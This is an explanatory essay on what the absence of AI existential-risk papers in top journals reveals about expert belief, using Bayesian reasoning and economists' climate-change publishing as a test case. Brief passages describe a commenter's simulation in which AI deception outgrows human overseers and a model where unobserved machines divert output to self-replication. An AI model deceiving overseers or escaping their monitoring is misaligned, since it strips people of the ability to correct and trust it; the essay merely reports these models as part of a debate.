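# What the absence of risk papers in top journals tells observers about expert belief

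## What do people infer from the missing papers?

Scientists report their results mainly in academic journals, and people outside science often look to the leading ones to learn what a field takes seriously. This works fairly well for a harm that has already occurred somewhere. It is harder to do for a *speculative risk*, which is a possible harm with no past instances from which anyone could estimate its probability. Someone may search the *top journals* (*Nature*, *Science* and the few most selective venues of a field) and find few or no *risk papers* on it, meaning papers whose main claim is that the harm is possible, likely or severe. If they conclude from the lack of reports that there was nothing to report, they are making an *argument from silence*.

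The liveliest current example is existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, discussed it with Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk in 2023. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, reproduces the central passages. Cowen pointed out that anyone worried about COVID or climate change can look at many models, decide whether they like them and check them against data. He had asked well-informed acquaintances for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and he concluded that after some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He did not want to dismiss the idea, but he wanted those worried about it to "join the discourse of science" and show their assumptions.

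In April 2023, Cowen had already framed the complaint in terms of journals in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*. He asked GPT-4 for the leading attempt at a canonical, refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which fits. Chatbots were weak search tools at the time, but Cowen fairly replied that they tended to invent references, so a denial carried some weight. The people he asked did no better, and one answered "zero". He then asked young readers drawn to the subject, "what would you infer from that absence?"

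A formal model states its assumptions, usually in equations, and derives its conclusion from them, so a critic can change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) is Cowen's response to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. People will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, which pushes selection towards pleasing AIs. People can also set terms that reward an AI for good behaviour, as employers do with workers. For Cowen, the main question was whether those pressures would keep the whole system tolerably cooperative, and he did not find an answer in Hendrycks' verbal arguments.

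One commenter replied to the EconTalk challenge by pointing to a report by Joseph Carlsmith that sets out a series of steps, all of which must happen for there to be a catastrophe. Another thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a pretence of knowledge, since nobody knows what the technology will make possible. A third built a small simulation in which the AIs' alignment with human aims first improves, then collapses once their skill at deception exceeds the capacity of human overseers. This commenter reported that Cowen agreed the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

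In October 2023 Cowen took back part of his complaint. "We finally have a model of some of these claims," he wrote of Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes' *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In that model, profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Machines that divert output towards making more machines can then displace those that serve efficient production. If firms cannot observe their machines perfectly, human consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable competitive equilibrium. As economists usually do with a model, Cowen suggested changes, such as letting costs rise with scale or allowing richer contracts between humans and machines.

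Cowen kept making this demand after the concession. In June 2025, in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, he repeated what he called his line of several years, that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling." He was responding to a blogger's critique of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. By then, people worried about AI risk had produced a model, and Cowen objected that nobody had vetted it before release.

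### Disbelief, weak arguments or low risk

After a fruitless search like Cowen's, people may conclude that experts do not believe in the risk, that the arguments for it are too weak to publish, or that the risk is small. People move from one of these conclusions to another without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

Missing papers are evidence of what experts believe about the risk only if experts who believed in it would have written such papers and editors would have published them. So an observer needs to know how researchers choose topics and how editors choose manuscripts. *Elicited belief*, which is what experts say they think when asked directly, is even more useful.

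To judge how strong the arguments are, one has to read them. Cowen recognized this. He granted that top journals "can be closed or unfair", and he suggested that authors post their paper online with the referees' reports so that others could judge. The reports would show whether the referees had found a mistake or had merely thought the topic unsuitable. A paper's absence from a journal cannot show this, because the manuscript may have been fatally flawed or may never have been written.

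To infer the size of the risk from missing papers, observers must also assume that what experts believe, or can demonstrate, corresponds to the actual danger. Sometimes it does, but a whole profession can be wrong, and a danger can exist before anyone knows how to model it.

Experts' beliefs about a danger can differ from what journals publish about it. A referee can think a danger is real and still reject a bad paper about it. Ely and Szentes can show that catastrophe follows from their assumptions without persuading any colleague that the assumptions hold.

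Cowen's own point is mostly about the arguments. The episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* has him arguing that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case", and he nowhere offers the missing papers as proof that experts privately disbelieve. He mentions in passing in a June 2023 newspaper column, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, that he does not think the current trajectory of AI poses an extinction risk, but he does not base that view on the state of the journals. The blog post on GPT-4 says outright that none of its complaints make the claims of extreme risk wrong.

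At one point in that post, Cowen does lean towards a conclusion about the risk. He reasons that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, "surely some kind of modeled demonstration" of the mechanics ought to be possible. This argument against very high estimates depends on the assumption that people can write down in advance how a likely catastrophe would work. The commenter who saw any mathematics as pretence would reject that assumption. The argument also has little force against someone who puts the risk at 2%.

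The most important inference for outsiders is about what experts believe, and it is the main question here. People who cannot weigh the technical arguments themselves have to rely on those who can, so they need to know what those people think.

In 2025 Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, warned that if research journals keep the debate out, the public and policymakers will conclude that the entire economics profession is certain that transformative AI will never arrive and that existential risk from AI does not exist. He wrote that this is clearly not the consensus, though he did not claim that economists generally are alarmed. He offered no survey of economists as evidence, and he had a stake in the matter because editors had repeatedly rejected his own paper on the subject.

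Later events support half of what he said. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement released in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement holds that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the list of signatories was nearing 2,000 within days and included Cowen. It also observes that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague. Many prominent economists therefore think transformative AI may come. The statement doesn't show what they believe about extinction, because the only risk it names is large-scale job displacement.

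The public can be unaware of what specialists discuss. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that September when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views. Few of those readers would have consulted a journal, so the episode is weak evidence that journals misled them. But it shows why outsiders have begun to ask what the experts believe.

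### How a paper reaches a journal

Authors send a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor first checks whether it is interesting enough to go further and whether it fits the journal's *scope*, its stated range of subjects, methods and article types. If not, the editor rejects it without consulting anyone else, which academics call a *desk rejection*. Otherwise the editor sends it to referees, typically at least two specialists whose names the authors do not learn. The referees recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Authors usually have to revise a manuscript before it is accepted, which can take several rounds. If it is rejected, they can start again at another journal.

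Outsiders normally see only the papers that journals publish. If they search for papers on a topic and find none, they cannot tell whether nobody wrote one, editors rejected every manuscript without sending it to referees, or referees are still reviewing submissions.

Growiec's own paper illustrates the delay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets out scenarios of existential risk and economic growth under transformative AI ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). Growiec and Prettner posted it publicly on 10 March 2025, and Growiec lists its journal publication as 2026, in *Economic Modelling*. Anyone who searched only journals in the summer of 2025 would have missed it, and a search limited to the few most prestigious economics journals would still miss it now.

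In 2025 the two economists posted a *preprint*, a version of a paper that authors put on a public server before peer review or without it. Machine learning researchers publish mostly through preprints and conference papers rather than journals. Referees review conference papers too, but to a fixed timetable, and a paper at a leading conference such as NeurIPS or ICML counts for as much as a journal article does in other sciences. Even conferences are too slow for some. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that the fastest ones take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". AI safety research also spreads less formally, through the web forums, forecasting and prize competitions that *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*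 lists alongside research papers. But Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who announced a new peer-reviewed venue in *An alignment journal coming soon*, argue that preprint servers and forums, though faster, generally give up certification of quality and institutional legitimacy, both of which Cowen was asking for.

Journals also publish *commentary* alongside research. Research articles report a study or a model and are reviewed by referees. Commentary includes editorials, policy forums and opinion articles, in which a journal's staff or invited authors give their views, often without outside review. The difference matters when someone cites a famous journal as evidence of what scientists think. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly quote a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms. The editorial gave the views of the journal's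 editors and was not based on a study.

Not every research article that mentions existential risk is a risk paper, either. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi studied how talk of doom affects people's concern about AI's present harms. A keyword search for risk papers in top journals would count this article, although it takes no position on whether doom is likely.

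### Which experts?

Asking whether experts believe in a risk assumes that someone has said which experts. The choice is easy for a cracked bridge but harder for extinction by AI, because the case for it spans several fields. Machine-learning researchers know how fast the systems improve and how they fail, economists can say something about how competing firms would deploy them, and biologists would have to judge whether a pathogen designed with AI could spread as some people fear. Nobody is an expert on the whole argument. Cowen met the same difficulty when he asked GPT-4 for the answer of a leading expert "in the relevant fields", and suggested computer science, population ecology and systems theory.

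Cowen has also used this point against AI researchers. In a Star Tribune column, he recalled that public health officials, trained to put safety above all else, had struggled with the trade-offs of pandemic policy. He feared that the public would again be "trusting the wrong experts", this time on AI. He named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about the technology, as one of those speaking out. By Cowen's reasoning, Hinton's opinion would carry a good deal of weight on what the machines can do but much less on how societies will respond.

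The answer depends on which group is asked. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of people surveyed across the AI field named existential risk as their biggest worry. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Both findings can be accurate, because someone may rate extinction at 10% and still worry more about something nearer. The wording of the question also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a researcher who regretted answering one such survey because it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

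No definition of the expert group is neutral. Many people who study the risk full time took up the work because it already worried them. Researchers in neighbouring fields were not selected in this way, but many of them have never examined the arguments.

Where to look for experts' papers depends on their field. The absence of risk papers from top economics journals is evidence about economists at most, and computer scientists are more likely to present their views at conferences. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly work, so the indexed literature does cover the subject even if the top journals hold little on it. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), computer scientists and some analytic philosophers dominate that sample, while critics of the idea of existential risk seem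 to publish elsewhere. A reader who took absence from those indexes as proof of what scholars think would conclude that hardly anyone doubts the risk.

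## When does silence count as evidence?

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar motto. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. A visiting bear usually leaves tracks, so someone who looks around the cabin and finds none has some reason to think that no bear came. But if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, finding none is not evidence that no bear came, because the snow would look the same either way.

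The absence of risk papers from top journals is evidence that experts don't believe in the risk only to the extent that such papers would be more likely if they did. The papers would be missing if experts saw no danger, but the observer also has to ask how often they would be missing if experts were worried.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let B be the hypothesis that most researchers competent to judge a risk think it serious, and D the hypothesis that they do not. Let Z be the observation that a search of the top journals found zero risk papers. The probability of B given Z, written P(B | Z), is the probability that B and Z are both true divided by the probability of Z. The probability that both are true also equals P(Z | B) × P(B), so

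P(B | Z) = P(Z | B) × P(B) / P(Z)

The same holds for D. Dividing the equation for B by the equation for D removes P(Z) and leaves

P(B | Z) / P(D | Z) = [P(B) / P(D)] × [P(Z | B) / P(Z | D)]

The left side is the odds, after the search, that experts believe in the risk. P(B) / P(D) is the odds before the search, based on everything else the observer knows. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Its numerator, P(Z | B), is the chance of finding no risk papers in a field of worried experts. This chance is high when worried experts rarely write such papers or editors rarely accept them. The denominator, P(Z | D), is the chance of finding none in a field that is not worried. It is usually high too, though a few people in such a field may still write risk papers.

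If the ratio is 1, the search should not change anyone's mind. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Astronomers would report no teapot whether or not it was there. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the silence counts against belief.

The ratio differs from 1 only if a source's decision to speak is linked to the truth. Young and colleagues gave 325 British participants short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. If the question was whether the reforms had made the nation richer, participants took the silence as a sign that they had not, since a politician who could honestly claim this success would presumably have done so. They drew this conclusion more strongly when the politician was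 the finance minister than when it was a junior member with no access to the figures. The inference was also stronger when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

Similar reasoning applies less well to researchers. Someone who studies a danger has a motive to publish an alarming result, so failure to publish one might suggest that they don't believe it. But a researcher can also sincerely believe in a danger and have no demonstration that would satisfy a referee. The experiment's model doesn't allow for this because it deliberately treats honesty and accuracy as a single constraint.

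The model also allows for a source that is silent because it knows nothing about the matter, and hypothesis D has to include this case. Experts who have examined a risk and dismissed it will write few risk papers, and so will experts who have never thought about it. The absence of risk papers can't distinguish between these two groups, however strong the evidence against B becomes.

### From belief to print

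Historians face a similar problem when a chronicler fails to mention an event. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew splits the problem into three questions. If the event had happened, would the chronicler have noticed it? If so, would the chronicler have recorded it? Would the record have survived and become known to historians today? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate of how likely historians would be to have a report if the event had happened.

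Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that the event never happened, and assumes that nobody would report an event that hadn't happened. If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.73, and silence raises the chance that nothing happened from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 0.67, the product is only 0.30 and the chance stays below 60%, so the argument is weak even though each step is more likely than not.

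A belief also has to pass through several steps to become a journal article, and the observer can estimate the number of papers to expect by multiplying them:

expected papers = capable researchers × share who write on the risk × share of those who submit to a top journal × share of submissions that editors accept

Each share applies only to the people or papers left after the previous step. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They assume that each author writes one paper in the period searched, and that if experts don't believe in the risk, one tenth as many write about it as would if they believed in it, while the other shares stay the same. Some would still write because a minority may disagree with its field, or because a researcher may find it worth showing that a harm is possible without thinking it likely. Published refutations do not count as risk papers.

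If events occur independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding none. When the expected number is m, that chance is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718.

| | Few write, editors accept little | Many write, editors accept more |
|---|---|---|
| Capable researchers | 200 | 200 |
| Share who write on the risk | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of those who submit to a top journal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
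| Share of submissions that editors accept | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Expected papers if experts believe | 0.5 | 10 |
| Expected papers if experts disbelieve | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance of zero papers if experts believe | 0.61 | 0.00005 |
| Chance of zero papers if experts disbelieve | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| An even chance of belief falls to | 39% | 0.01% |

In the left-hand column, 20 of the 200 researchers write about the risk, ten of them submit to a top journal, and editors accept one submission in twenty, so the expected number of published papers is one half. Even if the whole field is worried, a search will most likely find no papers. Finding none should therefore make an undecided observer only slightly more inclined to think that experts disbelieve in the risk.

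In the right-hand column, 100 researchers write, 50 submit and editors accept a fifth of the submissions, so worried experts would produce ten papers. Finding none is then nearly decisive evidence that experts are not worried. An observer who was 99% sure beforehand that they were should drop to about 1%. The hypothesis about what experts believe is the same in both columns, which differ only in how readily researchers write papers and editors accept them.

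The ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is e^(−d), where d is the number of papers expected under belief minus the number expected under disbelief. The difference is 0.45 papers on the left and 9 on the right. A ratio of 1 to 20, which most people would call strong evidence, requires a difference of about three papers. On the left, the guess about disbelievers hardly matters. If they wrote nothing, the even chance would fall to 38%, and if they wrote half as much as believers, it would fall to 44%.

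Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, objects to this whole approach because Bayes' theorem cannot produce numbers unless someone first supplies them. He thinks the argument has to rest on the judgement of a person who knows the sources well. Milstead answers a similar worry by calculating the result with the highest and lowest probabilities that one could reasonably grant. For journals, the results vary widely. Depending on the field, one could plausibly expect 0.5 papers or 10, and finding none is almost no evidence in the first case and almost conclusive in the second. Someone who knows nothing about how often researchers write about a risk, or how editors treat their submissions, cannot tell how strong the evidence from silence is, but researchers can study both.

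In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer (2024) questions the "probabilistic view" that absence counts as evidence only if finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such high expectations, because so little survives, yet they appeal to absence anyway. This is a good objection to a rule with a threshold, but the likelihood ratio has none. Even if the expected number of papers was only one half, finding none is weak evidence, though there is a danger that people will treat it as strong.

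### When one policy stops every paper

The Poisson calculation treats the decision on each manuscript as independent of the others. If fifty researchers each submitted a paper with the usual one-in-five chance of acceptance, fifty independent rejections would be very unlikely. But if the editors of all the top journals regarded speculative risks as outside their scope, that shared view would explain all fifty rejections.

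Suppose the observer gives such a policy a 20% chance, whatever the experts believe. Using the right-hand column of the table again, the chance of zero papers if experts believe is now 0.2 from the policy, plus a negligible amount from bad luck without it. If experts disbelieve, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.49. The likelihood ratio rises from about 0.0001 to 0.40, so an even chance of expert belief falls to 29% instead of 0.01%. The expected number of papers if experts believe falls only from ten to eight, so an observer who looked only at that average would still think the silence nearly decisive.

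The policy hides evidence, like the friend who covers up bear tracks. Stephens requires a reasoner to take all relevant background knowledge into account because one extra fact can turn good evidence into none. Searching more journals doesn't help if their editors share the policy, just as searching more snow wouldn't help if the friend had covered the tracks all around the cabin.

Authors who expect a desk rejection may not submit, and those with nowhere to submit may never write the paper. A single editorial policy can therefore lower three of the factors in the chain while looking to outsiders like a lack of interest among researchers. Fashions in hiring or funding alone could have the same effect. The observer can partly test for a shared policy by checking whether the same journals print papers on other speculative risks. If they do, a general policy against such papers is less likely,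 and silence on the risk in question is stronger evidence.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People who conclude that there is nothing to worry about more often rely on the thought "If that were true I would have heard about it by now" than on a likelihood ratio, which hardly anyone works out. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, used the thought as the title of a 2011 book chapter. It is often sound. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg points out that a sports fan who fears that the team will trade its star player can reasonably take the absence of news to mean that it hasn't yet done so. But Goldberg also recalls telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen considerably over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard. The fall was real but had received relatively little news coverage.

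*Coverage* is the degree to which people can rely on a source to report something if it is true. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's five conditions on beliefs based on the absence of a report. There must be a source that reports on such matters, its coverage must be reliable, and enough time must have passed for it to find out and report. The person must also have seen no such report, and must be receptive, meaning that a report would have reached them if the source had made one. An outsider who concludes that experts are not worried because top journals contain no risk papers needs all five conditions to hold.

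To count as evidence, silence must first come from a source that sets out to report the matter in question. Journals publish findings and arguments, and none undertakes to report what researchers in its field believe. Duncan describes a stricter version of this requirement, which John Lange drew in 1966 from handbooks for historians. A document's silence about an event is telling if the author meant to list every event of that kind and could not have overlooked this one. *Nature* does not meet this test, because its editors don't mean to list every danger that scientists fear.

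Reliable coverage depends on the last three factors in the chain from belief to print, and it can vary by subject within one journal. A medical journal might reliably cover the results of large drug trials but not doctors' fears about drugs that nobody has made yet. A speculative risk has no trial to report and no past case to describe, so a worried researcher may have nothing in the form that the journal normally prints.

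How much time must pass before silence counts as evidence depends on how quickly the subject changes. A publication delay like that of Growiec and Prettner's paper hardly matters for a danger that has stayed the same for decades, but it matters a good deal when the technology and expert opinion about it can change within months.

Outsiders can easily tell whether they have met a report, but this means little without receptivity. Few outsiders read journals, and the rest depend on a chain of other people to pass the news on. Pedersen and Kallestrup endorse a requirement, which the philosopher Axel Gelfert calls "epistemic penetration", that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A national news agency, for instance, relies on a global agency, which relies on its reporters in the field. A risk paper in a specialist journal might never reach outsiders, or might reach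 them as a story about something else.

Pedersen and Kallestrup consider a source whose coverage is good enough that, for most claims in some domain, a person has evidence for the claim through the source if and only if the claim is true. They conclude that when the person lacks enough evidence to justify believing a claim in that domain, this lack is itself enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false. They restrict this conclusion to suitable domains and suggest that arithmetic may not be one, because some of its truths can't be proved within a given formal system.

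Speculative risks may be another unsuitable domain for inferring from silence that a danger isn't real, since a real danger may be impossible to demonstrate. Expert worry is easier to report, because researchers know whether they are worried even if they cannot prove that they should be. Eva and Hartmann (2017) argue in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that under certain conditions the absence of an argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. Cowen's argument against very high estimates of AI risk has this form.

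Outsiders need grounds other than the silence itself for trusting the journals' coverage. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, holds that people can gain knowledge from their own ignorance if they know independently that they would have known otherwise. An outsider who argues that the journals must cover existential risk because they are serious, and that their silence therefore shows what experts think, assumes the point in dispute. Independent grounds would include cases in which experts' worries about similar risks did reach those journals.

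### Coverage of expert opinion

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies Goldberg's idea to experts. He thinks laypeople may trust a scientific consensus even when they meet an objection that they have never seen an expert answer. To do so, they must be able to justifiably believe that experts would have addressed any objection worth addressing, that a good enough objection would have changed expert opinion, and that news of the change would have reached them. They don't need to see the experts reply, and seeing it would not help them much, because judging a reply takes the same expertise as judging the objection.

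Levy recognizes that news of a change in expert opinion does not always reach the public. A video might claim that doubling carbon dioxide causes 2.45 to 3.98 degrees of warming, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer cannot dismiss this claim on the grounds that the news would have spread, because the difference is too small for newspapers to report. A viewer cannot dismiss a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini this way either, because too few people care about it. Levy thinks laypeople can rely on news coverage for the broad outlines of scientific beliefs that are central to public policy.

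This suits climate change better than a speculative risk. A danger that nobody has yet experienced may begin as a concern of a few specialists, as obscure to the public as the date of the Santorini eruption, and become central to policy only later. Silence is weak evidence in the early period, which is also when a warning would be most useful. The risk of extinction from AI is no longer obscure. If leading AI researchers now announced that they had stopped worrying about it, the news would probably reach most people who follow the subject, but through newspapers and social media. Levy's principle therefore supports an inference from the silence of the news as a whole, without giving special weight to the silence of journals.

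Levy also admits that people cannot tell by introspection whether they have good coverage. Someone who wrongly dismisses a sound objection because "experts would have dealt with it" may feel just as well informed as someone who rightly dismisses a bad one. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's reasoning as a special case of how people end arguments, and notes that it keeps exchange to a minimum. People use it to dismiss surprising claims, which saves time when the claims are absurd, but nobody then hears the reply that might have shown the coverage to be poor.

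The problem is worst in an epistemic bubble, a circle of people and sources that leaves out relevant information. Its members can sincerely say they would have heard of any serious opposing view. An economist who reads only the leading economics journals might conclude that no serious person worries about extinction from AI. Someone who reads only AI safety forums might think there are no good objections to that worry from serious people. Both would become more confident in their mistakes if they checked more sources inside the same circle.

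### Papers that stop and papers that nobody finds

An observer can learn little from a topic's absence if the topic has never appeared in the journal, because the journal may never have been open to it. The absence is stronger evidence if the topic used to appear, because the earlier papers show that researchers once wrote about it and editors once accepted their work. Duncan discusses the Sherlock Holmes story in which someone steals a racehorse at night and the stable's dog does not bark. The dog would normally bark at a stranger, so Holmes infers that it knew the thief.

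If a group of journals has printed an average of five papers a year on a danger, and the papers appear independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is less than 1%. An observer who sees such a year can be fairly sure that something has changed, but it is harder to say what. Duncan points out that the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story might have been asleep or drugged, which Holmes never rules out. Researchers may have stopped believing in the danger, or the remaining questions may have become too dull for a top journal. Researchers may even have become so alarmed that they are withholding their papers, as physicists did with nuclear fission, in which case the silence would be evidence of belief.

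All of this assumes that the papers do not exist, but an observer knows only that a search did not find any. A poor search weakens the evidence. For the right-hand column of the table, suppose that the observer has only a one in five chance of finding each paper that exists. The number of papers they can expect to find falls from ten to two if experts believe, and from one to 0.2 if they disbelieve. Finding none then lowers the probability that experts believe from 50% to 14%, rather than to the 0.01% that a complete search would give. Stephens notes that someone who never searched is certain to find nothing under either hypothesis, so their finding nothing is not evidence. He also suggests dating any claim of absence, as in "no bear tracks within the past week", and an honest report of a journal search would likewise name the journals and years it covered.

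An argument from silence has more steps when it relies on someone else's search. Milstead examines a Victorian argument by Walter Cassels that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias' works are lost, so Cassels relied on the later church historian Eusebius, who does not report that Papias mentioned them. McGrew's three questions therefore apply to both Papias and Eusebius, which gives six probabilities. If all six were 0.95, the silence would raise the probability that Cassels was right from 50% to about 79%. If all six were 0.6, it would raise it to barely more than 50%.

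Cowen was in a similar position when he asked GPT-4 and his acquaintances for a refereed model of AI catastrophe. Their failure to name one doesn't show that the journals held none unless they would have known about such a model and recognized it as an answer. A title search for "risk", "extinction" or "catastrophe" would have missed Ely and Szentes' *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* because its title contains none of those words.

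## Do researchers publish on the risks that worry them?

Testing whether researchers publish on the risks that worry them requires counting a field's papers on a risk and surveying its members about how much it worries them. Economics comes closest to having such a test, because economists have done both for climate change.

The world is already warming, and economists have data on the effects of climate change and formal models of its costs. If worried economists still wrote little about it, there is even less reason to expect papers from researchers who worry about a danger with no past cases.

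### Fifty-seven articles

In *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* (September 2019), Oswald and Stern accused their own profession of neglecting the greatest policy problem of the age. They had searched nine general economics journals for articles mentioning "climate", "carbon" or "warming". They read through the results to remove irrelevant articles, such as those on the climate of industrial relations, and also excluded book reviews, comments, special issues and conference papers. Of about 77,000 articles, 57 were on climate change, or roughly one in 1,350. The *American Economic Review* had published 19 of them, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most cited journal in the field, had published none.

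The proportion is a little less damning than it looks. In *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, Gomes counted only 11,356 articles in seven leading economics journals over the 25 years to 2024. The 77,000 articles from nine journals must therefore go back many decades, to years when hardly any economist could have written about global warming. But not all of the 57 are about risk, since an article on the best design for a carbon tax counts even if it takes the danger for granted.

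Even the count of zero depends on the search method. Diaz-Rainey, Robertson and Wilson, in *Stranded Research?*, used a different database, added the search term "greenhouse" and found one climate article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* between 1998 and 2015. Gaeta, Ghinoi and colleagues (2021), in *Economics research and climate change*, found another from 1917, about changes in the climate during the Roman Empire.

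Oswald and Stern suspect that economics is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Academic economists need to publish and to please referees. A young economist who sees almost no climate papers in the major journals may reasonably conclude that those journals are unlikely to accept one, and so write about something else. The next young economist then sees the same shortage of climate papers. If this is right, economists could all become more worried about climate change without publishing more on it, and the lack of papers would be almost useless as evidence of what they believe. Oswald and Stern thought that only editors and senior professors could change this, by offering new incentives.

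The numbers have risen since. Economics Observatory's *How have economists thought about climate change?* (2022) repeated the search in September 2021 and found 141 articles, including one in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the second includes conference papers. More than half of the increase came from the *American Economic Review*, whose conference volumes Oswald and Stern had excluded. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published another climate article in 2022, an estimate of deaths from climate change cited in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*.

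Wider counts also show growth from a low base. Gaeta and colleagues found that in 190 leading economics journals, including specialist ones, climate change accounted for more than 2% of output only from 2018 onwards. Gomes classed 271 articles (2.4% of the total) as about the environment, a broader category than climate. According to Rethinking Economics' *Economics Journals' engagement in the planetary emergency*, 71% of the top 300 economics journals devoted less than 1% of their articles to climate change between 2000 and 2019.

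Economists who studied climate change mostly published outside the top general journals. Economics Observatory found 1,595 articles on the subject in three journals of environmental and ecological economics, more than eleven times as many as in the nine general journals. An outsider who read only the most prestigious journals would have missed most of the research.

### Asking the economists

*Why Do Relatively Few Economists Work on Climate Change?* (Pestel and Oswald, 2021) reports on a short survey sent in October 2021 to 1,754 members of the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), an international network made up mainly of labour economists. Of these, 281 (16%) replied. About two thirds of respondents were associate or full professors, and most worked in Europe or North America.

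Of these economists, 61% were very concerned about climate change and another 30% were concerned. Fewer than 1% were not concerned at all. Yet 72% had never done any research related to it, even counting work in progress. Pestel and Oswald gave those 203 people a list of possible reasons and asked which applied. Respondents could choose several, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for not having worked on climate change | Share saying it applied |
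|---|---|
| Not enough time or resources | about 80% |
| Other | 54% |
| No interest in the topic | 23% |
| Poor publication prospects | 12% |
| Discouragement by employer | 6.7% |
| No impact on society or policy | under 4% |

Comments at the end of the survey suggest that some people who answered "other" felt they lacked the expertise or thought entering a new field would take too much effort. Pestel and Oswald were surprised that lack of time came first, since tenured professors can study almost anything they like. But a worried professor with a full research programme has to drop something to start on climate change, and may reasonably leave it to colleagues who already know the subject.

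Among the very concerned respondents, 31% had worked on climate change, compared with just over 20% of everyone else. The invented example in the previous section assumed a much bigger gap, with a field of disbelievers writing a tenth as many papers as a field of believers. If disbelievers instead wrote about two thirds as many, finding no papers would lower the probability that the field believes in the risk from 50% to 46% if believers would write half a paper on average, and to 3% if they would write ten. Under the earlier assumption, those figures were 39% and 0.01%. This is only a rough guide, because the survey compares stronger with weaker concern rather than belief with disbelief. Some respondents may also have become very concerned because they had studied the subject.

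The main weakness of the survey is self-selection. The invitation mentioned research on climate change, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Pestel and Oswald therefore treat the 28% who had done such research as an extreme upper bound. The 91% figure for concern is probably too high as well, and the true share could be well below it. If every economist who ignored the invitation was unconcerned, the share would be only about 15%, though that is hardly plausible.

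Self-selection cannot explain away the gap between worry and research among the 281 people who replied. Only about 27 of them were less than concerned. Even if all 27 were among the 203 who had not worked on climate change, about 175 of those 203 were concerned. An outsider who assumed they were unconcerned because they had no papers on it would have been wrong about at least 85% of them.

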